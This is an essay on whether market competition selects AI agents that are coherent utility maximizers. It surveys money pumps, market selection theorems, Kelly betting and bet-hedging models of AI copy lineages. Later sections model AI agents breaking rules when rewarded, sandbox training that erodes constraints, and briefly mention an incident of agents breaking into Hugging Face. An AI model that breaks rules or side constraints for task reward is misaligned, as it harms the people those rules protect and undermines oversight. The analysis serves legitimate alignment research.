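John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern linked consistency to expected utility with a theorem about preferences over lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. They proved that an agent's preferences match those of an expected utility maximizer if and only if they satisfy four axioms. In the notation used here, $X \succsim Y$ means that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X \succ Y$ means that it strictly prefers $X$.

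- Completeness: for any $X$ and $Y$, either $X \succsim Y$ or $Y \succsim X$.
- Transitivity: if $X \succsim Y$ and $Y \succsim Z$, then $X \succsim Z$.
- Independence: if $X \succ Y$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ pY + (1-p)Z$ for any $Z$ and any $p$ between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then $pX + (1-p)Z \succ Y \succ qX + (1-q)Z$ for some $p$ and $q$ strictly between 0 and 1.

The assistant with the three carriers violates Transitivity, while a strict side constraint can violate Continuity. Suppose an assistant refuses any plan with any chance, however small, that it will forge a signature. No saving, however large or likely, makes up for that risk, so no ordinary utility function describes the assistant's preferences. In practice, it mostly loses the business it turns down.

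AI safety writers have often cited "coherence theorems" to show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will pursue dominated strategies, ones that are worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof doesn't mention losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

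Money pumps could fill the gap, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has proposed one for each axiom. But Thornley points out that the pumps for the other three axioms all assume Completeness, so a lot depends on whether a pump can force an agent to have complete preferences.

An agent violates Completeness if it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that can persist when one of them is slightly improved. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. This is easy to mistake for indifference, but someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take either one as soon as it contains an extra dollar. Contextual values can easily produce preferential gaps. The purchasing assistant has no set rate for trading savings against customer goodwill, so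 a slightly larger saving may not give it a preference.

The pump starts with an agent that has the egg and a dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange for both, and since the agent has no preference either way, it may accept. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg but not the dollar, which is strictly worse than what it had at the start.

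Thornley answers that the agent doesn't have to make the second trade. It can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it won't trade the album for the egg alone. Thornley argues that this policy protects the agent from every pump against Completeness. He also proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a strict preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a more formal rule by Petersen that serves the same purpose.

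Some critics reply that the policy amounts to changing the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up the egg and the dollar, it will always keep the album when offered the egg without the dollar, as if it preferred the album. Others find the policy clumsy, because the agent has to know every trade in advance when it could simply have ranked its options.

The second complaint is partly unfair. In the basic money pump, the agent only needs to remember what it turned down, which is easy for software that keeps a log. Thornley's guarantee does require foresight, since without it the agent could reach a point where every remaining option is worse than one it gave up. Thornley says that any loss would then be due to the agent's ignorance and not to its preferences. He may be right, but selection depends on the loss, whatever its cause. It is more useful to compare the agent with an equally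 ignorant one that has complete preferences, which would often suffer losses too.

### Wentworth's contracts

John Wentworth proposed looking for "selection theorems", results about which kinds of agent do well in a broad class of environments. *Understanding Selection Theorems* explains that the selection can come from AI researchers who scrap some designs and keep others, or from a market in which some traders thrive and others go bankrupt. One such theorem concerns a rule for sizing bets to maximize long-run growth.

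The results on dominated strategies fit this program loosely. They show that an agent playing a dominated strategy has a better one available, judged by its own preferences. A population moves toward the better strategy only if some agent already uses it and doing better by one's own preferences brings more money or more copies. For example, an agent that consistently prefers to give away everything it owns will go broke by satisfying that preference.

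Wentworth once defended agents with incomplete preferences. He argued that a market of utility-maximizing traders can't be exploited, even though the market as a whole doesn't maximize any utility function. An agent made up of "subagents" with different goals might therefore be a natural alternative to a maximizer. *Why Not Subagents?* reverses this position in response to a counterargument from Nate Soares. Wentworth's earlier model allowed subagents to trade goods but not to make contracts. He now argues that if they could make contracts, they would agree to deals that complete the preferences of the whole.

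Suppose the purchasing assistant can raise its customer satisfaction score by paying $2 a point for faster shipping or $3 a point for vouchers. It is frugal when it orders shipping, so it refuses the faster option, but generous when it handles complaints, so it pays for vouchers. A single policy with faster shipping and fewer vouchers would keep customers just as happy and save the company a dollar for each point it shifted from vouchers to shipping. A rival with that policy would have an advantage, even though no trader is exploiting the assistant.

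In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth considered only one way of choosing with incomplete preferences, which Thornley calls a myopic veto rule. An agent following it refuses any trade that leaves it worse off by even one of its utility functions. Thornley agrees that such an agent can end up following a dominated strategy, but his own policy avoids the problem.

His policy also works in the shipping example. Under it, an assistant that has turned down a point of goodwill for $2 can't later buy one for $3. This partly supports the critics, because each refusal limits what the assistant may pay later, and after enough offers it behaves much as if it had a price for goodwill. But it still has no reason to use that price in an unrelated job, or to have any price for things that nobody has offered it. Competition doesn't give it a reason either, since rivals gain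 an advantage only in situations that actually come up.

### Whether contextual values settle into one utility function

The remaining disagreement is about how far this process goes. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* quotes the shard theorist Alex Turner, who takes the moderate view and calls utility "a measuring stick which is pragmatically useful in certain situations." A person who cares about dogs and diamonds can use it to avoid wasting resources that would have brought more of either, without acquiring one utility function that applies in every context.

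On this view, contextual values can stay competitive, because an agent can remove the conflicts that lose it resources and leave the rest. In *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous DragonGod would refuse a pill that made them an expected utility maximizer, because it would destroy most of what they value. Other agents with contextual values might refuse for the same reason, which gives some reason to doubt that agents will turn themselves into maximizers. The refusal is a weaker reply to the argument from competition, because a firm can replace an agent regardless of whether it would have taken the pill.

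One commenter suggests why evolution hasn't already produced maximizers. Animals adapted to their local environments and never became able to build an industrial civilization. Humans did, and they can build a coherent agent out of computers far faster than they could evolve into one. If this is right, the absence of maximizers in nature is only weak evidence against the prediction that competition among AI agents will produce them. But the argument isn't evidence for the prediction, and the commenter's examples of AI that doesn't get distracted are specialized systems such as AlphaZero, which plays Go.

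Another commenter argues that developers could always make a maximizer by wrapping an existing AI in a loop that evaluates plans and picks the best. They call this somewhat inefficient and a very bad idea for most goals, though developers who were determined enough might make it more efficient. Competition could motivate developers to do so, but only if the resulting agents did well. An inefficient loop starts at a disadvantage against agents that respond to familiar situations without evaluating every plan.

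A third comment distinguishes two senses of "coherence." An agent may be called coherent because its behavior in one situation doesn't undermine its behavior in another, or because it has a narrow, sharply defined goal. The commenter thinks that a language model trained only to predict text is already fairly coherent in the first sense, though its objective is extremely broad. Reinforcement learning probably makes goals narrower, but it may do nothing to stop an agent from undermining itself.

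So if a firm under pressure rewards its purchasing assistant only for cutting this month's spending, the assistant could become more relentless without becoming more consistent. It would still refuse the $12 express delivery and send the parcels late.

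## Economic models of which traders and firms survive

Economists have long debated a similar question about firms. Standard theory assumes that firms maximize profit, although few managers make the calculations this would require. According to the market selection hypothesis, the assumption is still reasonable because competition removes firms that don't act like profit maximizers and investors who don't act rationally. If the hypothesis were true in general, it would provide much of the support for the argument that market competition selects for AI agents that are coherent maximizers.

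### Alchian and Friedman

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "maximize profit" doesn't determine which action to choose when the future is uncertain, because one plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of loss. He proposed studying which firms survive instead of how managers decide. In his illustration, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of them planned their route.

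In Alchian's account, imitation plays the role of heredity, because firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common. But he claimed only that firms with positive profits survive, which requires them to be better than their actual competitors but not to be the best possible. In a race, he wrote, the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf."

Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953. He argued that a firm will prosper and expand if its decisions match informed maximization of returns, whatever drives those decisions. Otherwise it will lose resources and can continue only if someone supplies more from outside. He concluded that economists can treat firms as if they maximized returns. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a journal's special issue, describes Alchian's version as much milder because Alchian claimed only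 that outcomes would be relatively superior.

In Alchian's version, an AI purchasing assistant that wastes $400 on vouchers can dominate the market if its rivals waste $500, so the winner need not be a maximizer.

Alchian also warned against inferring skill from survival. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and about a dozen after a thousand. A century-old firm may therefore have been lucky, and nobody can judge how lucky without knowing how many firms started.

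### Winter's objections

The economist Sidney Winter criticized Friedman's essay in a 1964 reply. Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) describes the reply as an attempt to identify the circumstances in which selection of maximizers could occur. Winter later wrote in *Competition and Selection* (1987) that the selection argument had mostly served as an informal "crutch" for theories that assume optimization.

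One of Winter's objections is that profitable behavior may not last or spread. Suppose a shop charges $10 out of habit, and $10 happens to be the most profitable price. The shop prospers, but then its costs rise and the best price becomes $12. Its success came from charging $10, not from an ability to find the best price, so that success doesn't protect it. Rivals can't learn to maximize by copying the shop either, because it set its price by habit. He also pointed out that selection is weak where competition is weak.

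The first objection applies only partly to AI agents. A successful agent can be copied exactly, including its pricing method, while a firm run by people can lose its methods when staff leave. But copying also preserves habits that suited only past conditions, so an agent that always charges $10 is copied as accurately as one that recalculates its price.

Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which the hypothesis does hold. Firms pay for expansion out of retained earnings, so the most profitable firms grow fastest and eventually dominate. According to Blume and Easley's survey *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), this result depends on fixed prices and a technology that every firm shares. Nelson and Winter noted that the ranking of strategies by profit might change with market conditions.

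Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, let prices respond to firms' output. They confirmed that a profit-maximizing firm drives out a rival with an equally patient owner if the maximizer consistently earns a higher rate of return. But the market as a whole may still not behave as if it contained only maximizers. As successful firms expand, their prices fall, which can change which firms are most profitable. If prices are sensitive enough to output, the economy can cycle forever or move chaotically, and can even produce less than its resources allow.

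### Why long-run growth decides survival

Firms and traders reinvest what they earn, so their gains and losses multiply. This makes average profit a poor guide to who survives. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event that happens 60% of the time. It stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth each round. A win multiplies its wealth by $1+f$ and a loss by $1-f$, so after $n$ rounds with $H$ wins it has

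$$W_n = W_0\,(1+f)^{H}(1-f)^{\,n-H}$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ gives the average logarithm of growth per round:

$$\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{W_n}{W_0} = \frac{H}{n}\log(1+f) + \left(1-\frac{H}{n}\right)\log(1-f)$$

Over many rounds the share of wins, $H/n$, approaches 0.6. The whole expression therefore approaches the long-run growth rate

$$g(f) = 0.6\log(1+f) + 0.4\log(1-f)$$

If one agent's rate exceeds another's by $d$, the ratio of their wealth grows roughly like $e^{dn}$, so the slower agent's share of their combined wealth falls toward zero. To find the stake with the highest rate, set the derivative of $g$ to zero:

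$$\frac{0.6}{1+f} = \frac{0.4}{1-f} \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = 0.2$$

This is an instance of the Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956.

| Share of wealth staked | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin after the first loss |

An agent that maximizes expected wealth stakes everything in every round, because each extra dollar staked has a positive expected gain. After ten rounds its expected wealth is 6.2 times its starting wealth, compared with 1.5 times for the agent that stakes 20% of its wealth each round. But it has money left only if it has won all ten bets, which has a probability of $0.6^{10}$, or 0.6%.

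Both agents consistently maximize expected utility. The first agent's utility equals its wealth, and the second's equals the logarithm of its wealth. Neither can be money-pumped, and both know the odds, so consistency doesn't explain why the first almost certainly goes broke while the second almost certainly grows rich.

Luck can hide this for a while. If 1,000 agents of each type make separate bets, about six of the reckless ones will be solvent after ten rounds, each with 1,024 times its starting wealth. No Kelly bettor can have more than 6.2 times its own. Someone who looked only at the richest agents at that point would conclude that the market rewards staking everything, but a few rounds later there would probably be no reckless agents left. (A lineage that divides its copies among different bets is in a better position than a lone bettor, because one loss doesn't ruin all of them.)

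Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner found a similar gap between profit and survival in firms. In their 1999 model, owners choose how much of the earnings to reinvest and how much to take as dividends. A firm that maximizes the expected present value of dividends never keeps more than a certain reserve, because its owners would rather have the money now. Suppose that reserve covers five bad months, any good month refills it, and 30% of months are bad. The firm will then go bankrupt after about 49 years on average, the first time it has five bad months in a row. A firm that lets its reserve keep growing can avoid bankruptcy, but it is worth less to its owners. Competition that selects for survival can therefore work against the firms that serve their owners best.

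### Survival in complete markets

Traders set prices by trading with one another, whereas a betting agent faces fixed odds. The clearest results concern complete markets, where traders can buy a claim on every possible future event. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) describes a simple case in which either A or B happens in each period, and traders can buy claims that pay $1 if A happens or $1 if B does. Every trader has logarithmic utility and divides its investment between the claims according to its beliefs. The price of a claim then equals the average probability that traders assign to the event, weighted by their wealth.

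Suppose A happens 60% of the time. One trader knows this and another thinks the chance is 50%. If they start with equal wealth, the claim on A costs 55 cents. The accurate trader's wealth relative to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, each time A happens and by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, each time B happens. These are the same factors as for the Kelly bettor, so after 100 periods the accurate trader typically has about 7.5 times as much wealth as the other, and the price has risen to about 59 cents. Wealth moves between traders by the same formula that statisticians use to update the probabilities of competing hypotheses.

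The general result allows for differences in patience too. A trader's discount factor, $\beta$, measures how much it values consumption next period relative to consumption now. In the logarithmic case, the trader spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of its wealth each period and invests the rest. Blume and Easley define a survival index for each trader $i$:

$$s_i = \log\beta_i - \sum_{s}\rho_s\log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho_s^i}$$

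Here $\rho_s$ is the true probability of event $s$ and $\rho_s^i$ is the probability that trader $i$ assigns to it. The sum measures the error in the trader's beliefs and is zero only if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that its consumption falls toward zero.

Patience can therefore offset a mistaken belief. In the example, believing 50% when the truth is 60% lowers the index by 0.020. If the accurate trader spends 5% of its wealth each period, its index is −0.051. If the mistaken trader spends 2%, its index is −0.040, so it eventually owns nearly all the wealth. The price of the claim on A then settles at 50 cents, even though A's true probability is 60%.

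Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that in complete markets only discount factors and beliefs determine which traders vanish. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000 that if traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. Accurate traders survive because traders who disagree sell each other claims on futures the seller considers impossible. In the long run, only traders with correct beliefs still own claims on the future that actually happens.

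Survival also depends on how traders learn. Blume and Easley find that, other things being equal, the market favors traders who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs allow for the truth. Among these, it favors those with fewer unknowns to estimate. A trader who already knows that each period is independent of the last will outlast one who has to learn it, even though both end up with the same beliefs.

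In this result, traders' attitudes to risk don't affect whether they survive. This is consistent with the Kelly bet for two reasons. First, the theorem assumes that each additional unit of consumption is worth less than the last, and that the value of a unit grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, which excludes agents willing to risk everything. Second, traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy, so a cautious trader with correct beliefs can save enough to keep up.

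Blume and Easley showed in a 1992 model that, when saving rates are held fixed, the market favors whichever investment rule makes a trader's share of wealth grow fastest. Some rational rules don't do this, and traders who follow them can lose out to traders whose rules are inconsistent with rationality. This is close to a direct counterexample to the claim that markets select for consistency.

### Incomplete markets and noise traders

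Real markets don't offer a claim on every possible event, so the theorem can fail in them. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, some traders are irrationally optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Accurate traders see that saving now brings a poor return, so they save less, while the optimists keep saving. If accurate traders save 90% of their wealth each period and optimists save 97%, and both earn the same return on their savings, the accurate traders' wealth relative to the optimists' halves about every nine periods.

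In 1990, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs about what an asset is worth, can earn higher expected returns than accurate traders because they take on more risk. Blume and Easley point out that higher expected returns don't guarantee survival, since a bettor who stakes everything on every bet has the highest expected return but is likely to go broke.

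The same four economists argued in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate a market. The betting example shows how this could happen. Suppose two traders dislike risk much more than a Kelly bettor does (their relative risk aversion, a standard measure, is 4 instead of 1). One knows that the chance of winning is 60%, so it stakes about 5% of its wealth, which grows 0.9% a round. The other thinks the chance is 75% and stakes about 14%, and its wealth grows 1.8% a round because its mistake offsets part of its excessive caution. A Kelly bettor with the same mistaken belief would stake 50%, and its wealth would shrink by about 3% a round, so overconfidence helps only traders who would otherwise bet too little.

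Blume and Easley object that the 1991 model takes prices as given, so its traders aren't really trading with one another. If overconfident traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and accurate traders might then profit by betting against them.

### What the models favor in AI agents

None of these results was proved for AI agents, but the same arithmetic applies to a trading agent or an AI-run firm. The results offer little support for the idea that competition selects for consistency. Nearly all of the traders in the complete-markets theorem are consistent, including those who vanish, so the theorem mostly compares maximizers with one another. Inconsistency would affect an agent's survival only if it made the agent's predictions worse or wasted its money.

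The support for relentlessness is stronger but qualified. Patience raises the survival index, so an agent that reinvests nearly everything tends to outgrow one that spends its gains. An agent that stopped growing once it had enough would become a smaller and smaller part of the market. But growth also depends on not risking too much, and the Kelly bettor holds back 80% of its wealth in every round. Also, when an AI agent trades for a company, the owners usually decide how much money to withdraw, so a relentless agent whose owners want large dividends may lose to a milder one whose owners leave the profits in.

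A side constraint that costs an agent a fixed share of its wealth each round works like the proportional loss in the red-ball example. If the agent competes with an otherwise identical agent that lacks the constraint, its share of total wealth will shrink toward zero. A large enough advantage elsewhere can offset the loss. In the two-trader example, the accurate trader could give up nearly 2% of its wealth each period to honor its constraints and still keep pace with the mistaken one.

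Some constraints even help an agent survive. Suppose an agent that maximizes expected wealth would prefer to stake everything, but a rule limits it to a quarter of its wealth. The agent then grows its wealth 1.9% a round instead of going broke. The models also leave out rivals and customers who treat an agent differently because they know what it won't do.

Profitable agents displace rivals in these models, as successful agents do under any selection, but the trades are voluntary and no trader gains by lying or stealing. The theorems therefore provide no evidence that markets favor deceptive or predatory agents.

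### Assumptions that AI markets break

The theorems assume that each trader keeps the same preferences and the same way of learning forever. A company can give a losing AI agent new instructions, or replace it and keep the account. The capital then passes to a different strategy, and the strategies that spread are the ones companies judge successful. After ten rounds of the betting game, a company that copied the richest agent would probably copy one that staked everything.

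The basic models also have a fixed list of traders. An accurate trader that gains 2% a round on a mistaken one needs about 34 rounds to double its relative wealth. If new agents with fresh capital replaced both of them every 20 rounds, the ratio of their wealth would typically reach only about 1.5 before each replacement. Frequent releases of new AI models could likewise keep selection in a market from finishing. Even without new entrants, selection among firms can be slow. *Evolutionary Logics* describes simulations by Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison in which competition among organizations took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often persisted if they became established early.

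Friedman allowed that unprofitable firms could survive on resources from elsewhere, so outside funding breaks a condition of his argument. Blume and Easley found that capital markets can keep bad firms going. When investors disagree about which firms are profitable, those with wrong expectations may fund firms that don't maximize profit, and these investors' wealth may grow instead of disappearing. An AI-run firm could therefore lose money for years while investors believe in it, whatever values its agents have.

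The proofs also assume a limit on the economy's total resources. Blume and Easley note that the conclusions still hold if this limit rises slowly, but may fail if it rises too quickly. The theorem may therefore not apply if AI causes explosive economic growth.

### Whether thin margins strengthen selection

Strong competition may drive out firms whose scruples raise their costs. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that when firms compete actively, only those that come close to maximizing profit will earn enough to survive. Suppose that two firms sell the same service and one has costs 3% of revenue higher, perhaps because its AI agents follow stricter rules. If the lower-cost firm has a margin of 10%, the other still earns 7%. If competition cuts the lower-cost firm's margin to 1%, the other loses 2% of revenue every year and eventually has to close.

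This works through bankruptcy. If firms compete only by reinvesting their profits, thin margins make little difference. Suppose for simplicity that each firm's capital equals its yearly revenue. With the wide margins, the cheaper firm grows by 10% a year and the other by 7%, so the cheaper one takes about 25 years to double in size relative to its rival. With the thin margins, the cheaper firm grows by 1% a year and the other shrinks by 2%, so doubling takes about 23 years.

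Luck complicates the effect on bankruptcy. Suppose that yearly margins vary randomly around these averages with a standard deviation of five percentage points, and that any losing year closes the firm. With wide margins, 98% of the cheaper firms and 92% of the others survive the first year. With thin margins, the figures are 58% and 34%. Thin margins therefore select more strongly for the cheaper firms, but they also close 42% of them. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* reports a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which luck persists from one period to the next and extreme luck is fairly common. Selection in that model can favor the less skilled firms, because the best results come mostly from luck.

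Thin margins also make rare penalties more dangerous. A firm with $1 million in revenue and a 1% margin earns $10,000 a year, so a $50,000 fine for forged signatures costs it five years of profit. A firm with a 10% margin earns that much in six months. Tight competition therefore pushes agents to drop constraints that cost money every day, but it also pushes firms to keep those that prevent an occasional ruinous loss. Which pressure is stronger depends on how often forgers get caught.

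## Models of copies that face the same shocks

In the economic models, traders and firms go broke one at a time, but copies of a single AI model can all fail at once because they share weights (the numbers learned in training), often run on the same cloud provider, and tend to make the same mistakes. For example, if an online marketplace starts banning agents that message customers without consent, every copy that does this loses its account on the same day.

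If copies succeed or fail independently, the survivors replace those that fail, and the lineage grows at a rate set by its copies' average success. When all copies face the same risk at once, which economists call systematic risk, one bad period can wipe out a lineage with a high average success rate. Selection then favors lineages that survive every kind of period, even if some of their copies take an action that usually fails.

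### Brennan and Lo's two-action model

Thomas Brennan and Andrew Lo published a simple model of copies that face the same shocks in 2011. Each individual lives for one generation and takes one of two actions, the first with probability $f$ and the second with probability $1-f$. Its offspring inherit $f$. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, the same for everyone, and an individual's number of offspring depends on its action and the state. The lineage whose $f$ gives the highest long-run growth rate eventually outnumbers all others.

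Suppose that a copy of an AI agent produces three copies in the next period if its action fits the period and none if it doesn't. Customers reward finishing the task in 90% of periods, and in the other 10% they reward keeping a rule that gets in the way of the task. No copy can tell in advance which kind of period it is in. A lineage that sends a share $f$ of its copies to the task grows by a factor of $3f$ in a task period and $3(1-f)$ in a rule-keeping period, so its long-run growth rate is

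$$g(f) = 0.9\log(3f) + 0.1\log\big(3(1-f)\big)$$

$g$ is highest at $f = 0.9$, where it is 0.77 and the lineage grows about 2.17-fold per period. A lineage that always pursues the task triples each period until the first rule-keeping period, when it dies out. This happens on average in the tenth period, and the lineage has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 periods. A lineage that splits its copies 80 to 20 grows 2.09-fold per period, and one that splits them 99 to 1 grows only 1.88-fold, because a rule-keeping period leaves it with few copies.

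The best split again follows Kelly's rule, with copies in place of dollars. But a single copy is more likely to succeed if it always pursues the task (90%) than if it mixes its actions 90 to 10 (82%).

However, nine out of ten copies in the winning lineage still break the rule in a rule-keeping period. A lineage with a minority of rule-keepers survives, which is a much weaker result than the survival of an agent with a side constraint.

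*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, November 2026) applies the model to AI agents and examines what happens when its assumptions fail. If each copy serves its own customer and the customers judge independently, the risk averages out across copies and always pursuing the task is best. Otherwise, the best share of copies to put on the task depends on how often they face the same judgment. If customers reward the task 80% of the time, that share is 80% when the copies always face the same judgment, 88% when they do half the time and 97% when they do a tenth of the time.

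The result also depends on a failed copy producing no copies at all. In the threefold example, suppose that a copy that breaks the rule in a rule-keeping period still produces a tenth of its usual copies. By the paper's formula, the fastest-growing lineage then always pursues the task and grows about 2.38-fold. If instead a copy that declines a rewarded task keeps half its usual copies, the best share on the task falls to 80%. In these models, selection favors rule-keeping only when customers punish violations severely or forgive refusals.

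### Bet-hedging in plants

Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging, and the standard example is a desert plant that lives for one year. A drought kills all its seedlings at once, so the plant does better if some seeds stay dormant. The biologist Dan Cohen modeled this in 1966.

Brennan and Lo's general formula gives the best split. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the offspring from the first action in states 1 and 2, let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the offspring from the second action, and let $p$ be the probability of state 1. If each action does better than the other in one of the states, the best share for the first action is

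$$f^* = \frac{p\,b_2}{b_2-a_2} - \frac{(1-p)\,b_1}{a_1-b_1}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Suppose that it rains enough in 80% of years. A seed that germinates produces 10 seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and a seed that stays in the ground has a 90% chance of surviving until the next year. The formula says that 78% of the seeds should germinate. The plant's descendants then multiply about 3.8-fold a year in the long run. They would die out in the first dry year if every seed germinated, and would shrink by 10% a year if none did.

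The seeds hedge without having any values, whether one or several. Selection only needs a mechanism that makes some of them wait.

### Agents that learn what their environment rewards

Brennan and colleagues extend the model to agents that face many situations. In their example, an assistant is asked to share a document, and requests differ in how urgent they are, how sensitive the document is and whether the recipient has permission to see it. In each situation, humans reward sharing with some frequency, and the fastest-growing lineage shares with the same frequency, so it never shares where humans never reward sharing. On this account, a side constraint is the extreme case of a tradeoff.

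They compare three kinds of agent. One, which always pursues the task, grows fastest in a sandbox, a test environment where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent finished. Among humans, it dies out as soon as they reward following the rule.

Another kind weighs the task against the rule at a fixed exchange rate. It chooses the task with probability

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_T u_T - \theta_C u_C)}}$$

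where $u_T$ and $u_C$ measure what is at stake for the task and the rule, and $\theta_T$ and $\theta_C$ are weights that stay the same in every situation. Of the three, this agent is closest to the purchasing maximizer that put all its jobs on one scale. If it gives the task any weight at all, a valuable enough task will make it break any rule. In a simulated environment with 144 situations, including 60 in which humans never reward the task, even the best weights left its lineage falling behind the fastest-growing one by half about every nine generations.

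The third kind learns. For each situation it counts how often the situation has come up, $n$, and how often humans rewarded the task, $k$. It then chooses the task with probability

$$f = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its tendency before it has any experience. If both are 1 and humans rewarded the task in 15 of 20 cases, it chooses the task 73% of the time. The value of the task doesn't appear in the formula, so nobody can get this agent to break a rule by raising the stakes. After 20,000 simulated generations, its growth rate fell short of the best possible by about a fifteenth as much as the fixed-weight agent's.

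This gives some support for contextual tradeoffs over a single exchange rate, but the comparison favors the learner. The fixed-weight agent did better for roughly the first 1,260 generations, while the learner was still gathering experience. The fixed-weight agent is also a narrow example of an agent with one scale, and the paper points out that other single-score objectives can allow more flexible tradeoffs.

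Learning also makes an agent easier to corrupt. Suppose it has faced a situation 100 times among humans who always rewarded the rule, and then trains in a sandbox that rewards only the task. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it takes 100 sandbox exposures before half of its copies break the rule, but an evaluator who checks one copy at each exposure will probably see a violation within 12. With ten times as much experience among humans, it takes 1,000 exposures before half of the copies break the rule, but the evaluator will probably see a violation within 37. An agent that forgets is far more vulnerable. If each new outcome moves its behavior a tenth of the way toward whatever was just rewarded, seven sandbox exposures make at least half of its copies break the rule, however long it spent among humans.

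Competition could have the same effect without any retraining. Suppose a population contains many lineages, each with its own fixed tendency, and these tendencies initially follow a suitable distribution. Brennan and colleagues prove that selection then shifts the population's average behavior according to exactly the counting rule above. A long period in which customers paid only for finished tasks would therefore push the population toward breaking rules, much as a sandbox pushes a single learner. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), shows that if learning is fast enough, lineages that pass on what they learn adapt faster than those that change only by selection, and agents that also search for better behavior adapt fastest.

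Developers could instead build in a prohibition that experience can't change. This is ideal if humans never reward the forbidden action. If they reward it in 5% of cases, a lineage with the prohibition dies out after 20 exposures on average. In a small population, a very strong initial tendency to follow the rule is nearly as bad for survival. In a simulation with 100 copies, a learner that started with no leaning either way had a 92% chance of surviving 139 exposures, while one that started with the equivalent of 10,000 observations in favor of the rule had a 0.1% chance.

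The advantage reverses if one violation ends the whole deployment, as when a regulator withdraws a model. The copies that kept the rule then disappear along with those that broke it, so hedging doesn't help. Any agent with even a small chance of breaking the rule will eventually break it, so only a strict prohibition is sure to survive, provided humans never reward the forbidden action. These models favor a side constraint most clearly in this case, but only if regulators or customers punish the whole model and not just the copy that broke the rule.

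Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks in the simulated environment. Networks that learned to predict which action humans would reward, and that kept training on their whole history, came close to matching human frequencies. Networks trained by a basic form of reinforcement learning instead nearly always took whichever action humans rewarded more often in each situation. This is the best strategy for a single copy, but it causes the copy's lineage to die out. Ordinary reinforcement learning may therefore work against hedging, though these networks are tiny and nobody has yet run the language-model experiment that the paper proposes. The model also doesn't explain actual incidents. The paper mentions the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face but says that it doesn't establish how the agents acquired their behavior.

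### When selection favors helpful copies

Shared shocks can also favor agents that help people, even though helping slows their own spread. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models lineages with two kinds of copy. A self-directed copy uses everything it earns to make more copies, and a helpful copy spends a fraction $c$ of its earnings on a service to humans. The model is about selfishness and does not address whether selection favors consistency.

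Selection favors helpful copies only if humans treat them better than self-directed ones. A thriving human population can support more AI, but rival lineages benefit from this just as much as helpful ones do, without giving up anything to help.

Humans could pay copies to help. Suppose they reward a helpful copy with probability $s$ and mistakenly reward a self-directed copy with probability $1-s$. If the reward is a fraction $B$ of normal earnings, every copy in the fastest-growing lineage is helpful when $(2s-1)B \ge c$. If helping costs 10% of earnings ($c = 0.1$) and humans are 95% accurate ($s = 0.95$), a reward of about 11% of normal earnings is enough. People usually pay for commercial services, so payment may be the more important mechanism in practice.

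The more surprising result concerns help that nobody pays for. In each training and deployment cycle there is a probability $p$ of a shock, such as a failure of the lineage's shared infrastructure, that hits every copy. Humans then restore some copies, choosing helpful ones with the same accuracy $s$. Let $h_H$ be the number of offspring that a restored copy gains from human help and $h_A$ the number that each copy produces after a shock without it. The share of helpful copies in the fastest-growing lineage is

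$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} - (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Helpful copies serve as insurance. They grow more slowly in normal times, but humans bring them back after a failure.

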